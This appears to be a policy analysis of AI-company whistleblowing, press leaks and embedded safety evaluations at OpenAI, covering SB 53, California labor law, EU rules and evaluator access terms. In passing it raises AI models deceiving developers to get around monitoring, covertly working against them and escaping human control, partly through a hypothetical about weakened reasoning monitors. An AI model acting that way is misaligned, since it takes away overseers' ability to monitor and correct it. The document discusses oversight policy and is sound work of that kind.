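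Six of them said their sources seemed more nervous. One Washington reporter had lost sources who had talked for years but now feared for their security clearances and livelihoods. An editor said a source who had spoken to a colleague at length before the search stopped talking afterward. But a few national security reporters noticed no difference, one reporter's sources had already accepted the risk, and several journalists said their sources were angry rather than intimidated.

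The search also changed how reporters worked. Seven said they were relying more on pen and paper or meeting sources in public places. A reporter in Los Angeles recommended talking in person or, failing that, using Signal with disappearing messages. Disappearing messages are less safe for an AI company's employees, because such messages were reportedly part of the case against the researchers dismissed from OpenAI.

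The interviews are useful because they record lost sources, which published articles cannot show. But the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press spoke to a small group that may not be typical, and many of those who noticed more fear blamed the Trump administration's general hostility to the press. They could not easily separate the effect of one search from the effects of the government's other actions.

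Natanson reported a much larger effect. The Dissenter's *Reporter Raided By FBI Lost Contact With Over 1,000 Sources* says she told a court that she had received from dozens to more than 100 tips a day before the search and none afterward. She said in Nieman Reports' *A Tip Line, a Crackdown, and a Chilling Effect* (2026) that her tip line had "completely dried up" and that she had not published original reporting since 9 January.

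Fear was probably only part of the cause. The FBI had taken the devices that held her more than 1,200 Signal contacts, so she could not reach them. She had also attracted tips by reposting her Signal details on an online forum for federal workers each time she published a story. Without new stories, she presumably had fewer occasions to do that.

AI employees would probably react less strongly than Natanson's sources. A company cannot search a reporter's home, and most employees who talk to the press risk their jobs and future payouts rather than prison. But an engineer who stands to lose millions of dollars in shares may be as cautious as an official who could lose a security clearance.

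### Surveys of employees

A survey could reach people who never contact a reporter. AIWI has been running one with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The main part takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. AIWI asks about concerns employees could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns, and which channels they could use. AIWI also includes trivial questions that only employees should be able to answer, to exclude impostors.

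AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet. The results may not show much about the effect of any particular crackdown, because every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI says it does not compare companies. Without answers from before the dismissals, it would also be hard to tell whether OpenAI's employees had become more afraid. The most frightened employees may not answer at all, however well the survey protects them.

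AIWI has also interviewed current and former employees of leading AI companies. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. One expected reporting a concern to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". If many employees think this way, some were already keeping quiet before their company fired anyone, and a later fall in the number of sources would understate how afraid employees are.

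University of Manchester research found that AI engineers recognize ethical risks but workplace culture keeps them from acting on those risks. The researchers plan a larger survey, according to *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*. The same pressures may also lead engineers to refuse to talk to reporters, though that is different from failing to act at work.

Any figure for AI companies would need to be compared with one for workers generally, many of whom also fear speaking up. A survey of more than 1,000 Americans, commissioned by a law firm and published in Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), found that one-third of workers feared negative consequences if they reported misconduct. If a third of OpenAI's employees said the same, the company would be fairly typical in this respect.

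### The stories nobody writes

New leaks don't prove that a company's staff are unafraid, though the company can cite them as evidence. Readers see only the stories that reporters managed to publish. When an employee decides not to call a reporter, readers can't tell, and often the reporter doesn't know either.

Suppose a reporter needs two sources for a story, and each employee who knows about the subject has a 5 percent chance of talking, independently of the others. A crackdown then halves that chance. If 400 employees know about the subject, the probability of finding two sources stays above 99.9 percent. If only ten know, it falls from about 8.6 percent to 2.5 percent. Readers would still see stories about company-wide memos and reorganizations, but they would lose about 70 percent of the stories that depend on such small groups.

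These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits the stories published after OpenAI's dismissals, which many employees could have leaked. The pattern would also fit if the dismissals had scared nobody, since closely held secrets rarely reach the press anyway. Tenting makes it even harder to tell whether the dismissals scared sources, because it reduces the chance of finding two sources even if every employee is as willing to talk as before.

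A short gap in published stories can also be misleading, because a complaint may exist months before it is reported. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) recorded no publicly reported whistleblower or retaliation incidents at OpenAI since that summer. But Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher there, had left in September after writing an internal message about pressure to act as an advocate for the company. WIRED did not publish its story about this until December.

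The lists also use different definitions. AIWI counts OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics in September and October 2025 as a case, partly because Joshua Achiam, then an OpenAI employee, objected publicly. The Future of Life Institute recorded no whistleblower at OpenAI in that period. Neither list is necessarily wrong, but combining them would not produce a meaningful trend.

### How to count press sources

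A useful count would cover every story in a fixed set of news outlets that reveals non-public information about an AI company. Researchers would need at least a year of stories from before a crackdown and a year from after it. For each story they would:

- record whether the sources were current employees, former employees, investors, other outsiders or people the story does not describe;
- note whether the reporter had a document and whether any source spoke by name;
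- separate leaks from material the company released, such as the research leader's memo that OpenAI gave reporters in October 2026;
- record when the events happened as well as when the story appeared;
- estimate how many employees could have known.

They would then compare the company with another that had no crackdown over the same period. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the numbers of stories about the first company before and after, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ are those for the second, the relative change is

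(*A*₂ ÷ *A*₁) ÷ (*B*₂ ÷ *B*₁)

Suppose stories based on OpenAI's current employees fall from 48 in the year before the dismissals to 36 in the year after, while those about the other company rise from 48 to 54. The ratio of the two changes is 0.75 ÷ 1.125, or about 0.67, so OpenAI had a third fewer stories than the comparison would predict. Even a gap this large would be weak evidence that reporters lost sources. If stories appear independently, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six. Real stories come in clusters, which makes chance differences larger.

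It is too early to judge from story counts whether reporters lost sources after the 2026 dismissals. A rate of four stories a month would mean an average of eight in the first two months, but chance would often produce as few as four or as many as 12.

Finding a company for comparison would also be difficult. Anthropic has been hiring investigators to look for insider threats, so its employees may also have become more cautious. Since its shares began trading publicly in November 2026, it has had to publish financial information that reporters might once have needed a source to get. Using several companies would help, although a dismissal at OpenAI could also frighten employees elsewhere.

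Newsrooms could collect some of the missing data themselves. Each could keep a monthly tally of how many AI employees made contact, how many broke it off, and how many stories reporters dropped because they couldn't find a second source. A press-freedom organization could combine the totals without collecting names. The tallies would miss employees who never got in touch, so researchers would also need an anonymous survey asking employees whether they had considered talking to a reporter and decided against it.

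## Whether rules can separate a safety warning from a leak

Many people on both sides of the dispute would accept a compromise in which a company closely guards its weights and training methods but lets people share safety concerns freely. Anthropic follows roughly this principle with outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company therefore shows evaluators the sensitive material and lets them publish evidence and conclusions about the risks.

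The middle position works for ordinary employees only if they can tell beforehand which disclosures are safe. Lawmakers and companies can define safe disclosures by content, recipient or both. American law relies heavily on the recipient.

### Whom the law protects

| Rule | Who can use it | What they can disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Covered employees", who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem |
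| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Almost all employees in California | A suspected violation of law | Government agencies, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), a federal immunity | Anyone who might face a trade-secret claim | A trade secret, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court under seal |
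| Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Anyone | Possible violations of securities law | SEC staff |
| National Labor Relations Act | Most private-sector employees except supervisors and managers | Pay and working conditions, when employees act together | Colleagues, unions, agencies and often the press |
| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former staff, applicants, contractors, shareholders and others | Breaches of EU law in many fields, including the AI Act | The company, authorities and, in limited circumstances, the public |

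These rules protect employees in different ways. The federal immunity blocks a trade-secret lawsuit but doesn't stop an employer from firing the employee. Rule 21F-17 bars companies from impeding contact with the SEC, for instance by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. Section 1102.5 forbids retaliation, and Smith (2026), in a guide for the public, calls it one of the strongest tools a California employee has.

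California legislators wrote SB 53 for companies that build the most advanced AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The full definition, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, covers only certain kinds of incident, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

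A covered employee can report such a danger even if nobody has broken a law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that other employees have protection only when they report violations. It is unclear who counts as covered, and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the definition as too narrow. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth, set out in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

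Employees who do qualify need only show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished them anyway. A judge deciding whether to order temporary relief must also consider the chilling effect on colleagues, according to the text published by FindLaw.

European law goes further and sometimes protects people who tell the public. An appendix to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains that people may be protected if they have already reported the problem without getting appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe it presents an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if they fear that going to an authority would expose them to retaliation or that evidence would disappear. This comes close to the 2024 open letter's demand for protection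 when other processes have failed. The directive also normally gives a company three months to respond to a report, which partly answers the question of who decides that a process has failed.

### One finding, four recipients

Suppose a safety researcher in OpenAI's San Francisco office tests an unreleased model. Monitors that read the model's reasoning catch 60 percent of planted misbehavior, down from 90 percent with the previous model, so they now miss four times as much. Managers know this and plan to release the model anyway.

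If the researcher sends the result to California's attorney general, SB 53 may apply. Someone who tests models for misbehavior is probably a covered employee. But weaker monitoring is the loss of a safeguard, which a company could argue isn't yet a "specific and substantial danger". The researcher would have a stronger case if the same model had already tried to escape human control.

A violation would be easier to establish. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the risk of losing control of a model. If OpenAI promised a level of monitoring there that the new model didn't meet, releasing the model could break the law, and section 1102.5 would then protect employees outside the safety teams too. A researcher who wrote to California's emergency services office would have to rely on section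 1102.5, because SB 53's whistleblower section doesn't list that office, even though it collects incident reports under the same law.

Protection is less certain for an employee who tells a board member. SB 53 protects disclosures to "a person with authority over the covered employee". Directors oversee the executives who run the company, but a single director usually can't give a researcher orders, and no court appears to have decided whether one qualifies. The anonymous internal process that SB 53 requires at large companies is safer. The company must share reports made through it with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with those a report accuses. But the company could easily release a model before the next quarterly update.

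None of these American laws clearly protects a researcher who shares the result with an outside evaluator such as METR, which is neither a government agency nor the researcher's superior. The federal immunity covers trade secrets that reach an official "indirectly", so a researcher who asked METR to pass the result to the attorney general in confidence might have a defense against a trade-secret lawsuit, but OpenAI could still fire the researcher. Otherwise, the researcher's position depends on whether OpenAI permitted the conversation.

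Telling a reporter is the riskiest option. SB 53's list of recipients includes neither the public nor the press, although Tech Policy Press describes the law as protecting employees who warn the public. Labor law might help if several researchers complained together about pressure to skip safety tests, since that concerns their work, but a finding about a model's monitorability is mainly about the product. A colleague in Dublin who gave a newspaper the same finding could have a much better defense under EU law if it involved a suspected breach of the AI Act and the disclosure met one of the law's conditions for going public.

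A researcher who told all four might lose the protection earned by telling the first. OpenAI could say that it fired the researcher for talking to the newspaper and would have done so even if the researcher had not written to the attorney general. It would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, but a policy against press leaks and a record of enforcing it would help.

### Asking to see private messages

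OpenAI's security team reportedly asked three researchers in September 2026 to unlock their phones and show their Signal chats. Under section 980 of California's Labor Code, an employer may not require or ask employees to reveal passwords to their personal social media, open their accounts in its presence or hand over the contents. The definition of social media includes "instant and text messages", according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 980*, so it seems to cover Signal.

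The exception for investigations could well apply here. It lets an employer ask an employee to divulge personal content that the employer reasonably believes is relevant to alleged misconduct or lawbreaking, as long as the content is used only for that investigation or a related proceeding. CalChamber's *Restricted Access to Personal Social Media Account*, guidance from the state's chamber of commerce, takes this to mean that investigators can also require an employee to log in. The exception can be read more narrowly, because it mentions only divulging content, and the ban on making employees open an account in front of the employer has no exception of its own. On that reading, OpenAI could have asked a researcher for copies of relevant messages but not to open the app while an investigator watched.

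An employee in such a meeting would have to guess which reading a court would adopt. Section 980 forbids employers to punish someone for refusing an unlawful request, but not for refusing a lawful one.

The limit on how a company uses the messages could also matter. OpenAI was looking for the source of the Astra article, then dismissed the researchers on other grounds. The researchers' lawyers could argue that OpenAI used the chats for a second purpose, and OpenAI could answer that a single investigation covered both purposes. No court appears to have considered the question.

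### The federal bill

Congress has not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced on 15 May 2025. It would protect people who report AI security weaknesses or violations to Congress, the Justice Department or their own superiors. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay. The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on 3 August, lists only one enacted law among the AI bills it follows, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images published without consent. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

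In a letter, 22 groups urged the committee's chairman to back the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Because the bill covers security weaknesses, it might protect someone who wrote a memo like Aschenbrenner's and gave it to a manager. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill could leave out evaluators working under contract and employees who report violations of state AI laws. An employee who reported a breach of SB 53 might therefore have to rely on California law alone.

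### What OpenAI's policy allows

Companies can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, dated 12 January 2026, lets staff report to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first. By contrast, the agreements that whistleblowers described to the SEC in 2024 required the company's consent. The policy also protects any good-faith safety concern, so as written, the researcher with the 60 percent result would not have to prove a catastrophic danger.

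Employees can raise a safety concern internally with the compliance team or submit it anonymously through the Integrity Line. Compliance staff check whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They may pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that it concerns a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made. In the example, they might find that executives had seen the 60 percent figure and close the matter. This limit is sensible for staff who aren't experts in monitoring AI, but the process offers little to a researcher who thinks the executives knew the facts and chose badly.

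OpenAI says it cannot use the Integrity Line's technical data to identify anonymous reporters. But a report about a test that only four people ran can still help identify its author.

The policy is much stricter about other outsiders. It classifies unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks, as misconduct, and lists "using non-approved communication channels" as another example. OpenAI adopted this wording about eight months before its investigators asked to see the Signal chats, which supports its claim that the rules were clear, at least for conversations about company business. But the policy doesn't name the approved channels or specify who can authorize a conversation with METR. Other internal OpenAI documents may cover this.

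OpenAI has at least published its policy. In an undated comparison, AIWI called it the most comprehensive public commitment by a leading AI company. Anthropic had published a policy for reporting breaches of its own safety commitments, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none.

### What became of employee-like access

A company that doesn't want employees choosing which outsiders to trust can choose the outsiders itself and give them internal access. On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, the company announced a first phase with four organizations.

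| Evaluator | Subject of the first assessment | Known limits or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Free conversation only with pre-approved employees |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | Six weeks; no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
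| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

This access is useful, but it isn't what an employee has. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's Slack. If an employee who is not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the researcher in the example couldn't count on speaking to them in confidence. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

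OpenAI's publication terms with Apollo, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are a compromise between secrecy and warning. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly. The terms prevent Apollo from publishing rumors from employees, and the right to report a refusal makes it harder for OpenAI to suppress a finding quietly.

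Transluce will also disclose which access requests OpenAI declined. It accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and approves the staff who take part. The Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterization of the initial access and objected to what he described as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Nightingale judged the access insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*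 (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise by 5 December, though it could still do so. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. GovAI's paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly. OpenAI could use this as a standard for the next phase. Anthropic has described METR's access to Anthropic's systems as employee-like and says that METR will publish its results. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

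### When the warning is the secret

A warning such as "monitors now miss 40 percent of planted misbehavior" reveals no method. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* draws a related distinction between security vulnerabilities, which malicious actors could exploit, and behavioral flaws, which include most of the problems Transluce studies. Transluce tells developers about security vulnerabilities in advance, as is usual in cybersecurity.

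A safety warning is hard to separate from a leak when the danger comes from the method itself. Suppose monitoring got worse because a new model passes its internal numbers from one step to the next instead of writing its reasoning in words. Disclosing this would warn a regulator, but it would also tell a rival which design works.

Even a vaguer warning gives a rival some information. Suppose the rival has ten designs, each equally likely to be the right one, and each takes a month to test. It will need 5.5 months on average to find the right one. If it learns only that OpenAI's model has become hard to read, and just two of the ten designs would have that effect, the average falls to 1.5 months. These figures are invented, but the example shows why a company could object in good faith to a warning that contains no technical details.

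The law handles this case badly. Section 1102.5 exempts employers that act against employees for breaching trade-secret confidentiality, so OpenAI could argue that an engineer lost the section's protection by describing the method. SB 53 has no such exception, but it may not cover the engineers who designed the method and understand it best. The federal immunity applies only to reports of suspected violations of law. A safety researcher who reported a lawful but dangerous method to the attorney general could therefore have SB 53's protection against retaliation and still lack a clear defense against a federal trade-secret claim. EU law is more generous, since it can treat even a public disclosure of trade secrets as lawful if the person meets the directive's other conditions.

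Outside evaluators can see confidential information, but their contracts may stop them from sharing it. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property, and Transluce can't publish anything about a model that OpenAI uses only internally. The public might learn that a redaction had affected a conclusion without learning what the danger was.

In such a case, choosing the recipient carefully is better than continuing to edit the warning. The recipient has to understand the method, keep it confidential and be able to stop or delay the model. California's attorney general can seek fines for violations of SB 53 but can't block a release simply because a lawful method makes a model harder to supervise. The Safety and Security Committee can delay a release and hear the details without exposing them to rivals. But it belongs to the organization whose decision the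 researcher is questioning, and it doesn't have to tell the public what it heard.

A fixed delay would help with that last problem. OpenAI could agree to let an evaluator publish the full finding after, say, six months, when the method would probably be less useful to rivals. The delay wouldn't help people using the model in the meantime, so the committee would still have to decide whether to release the finding sooner.
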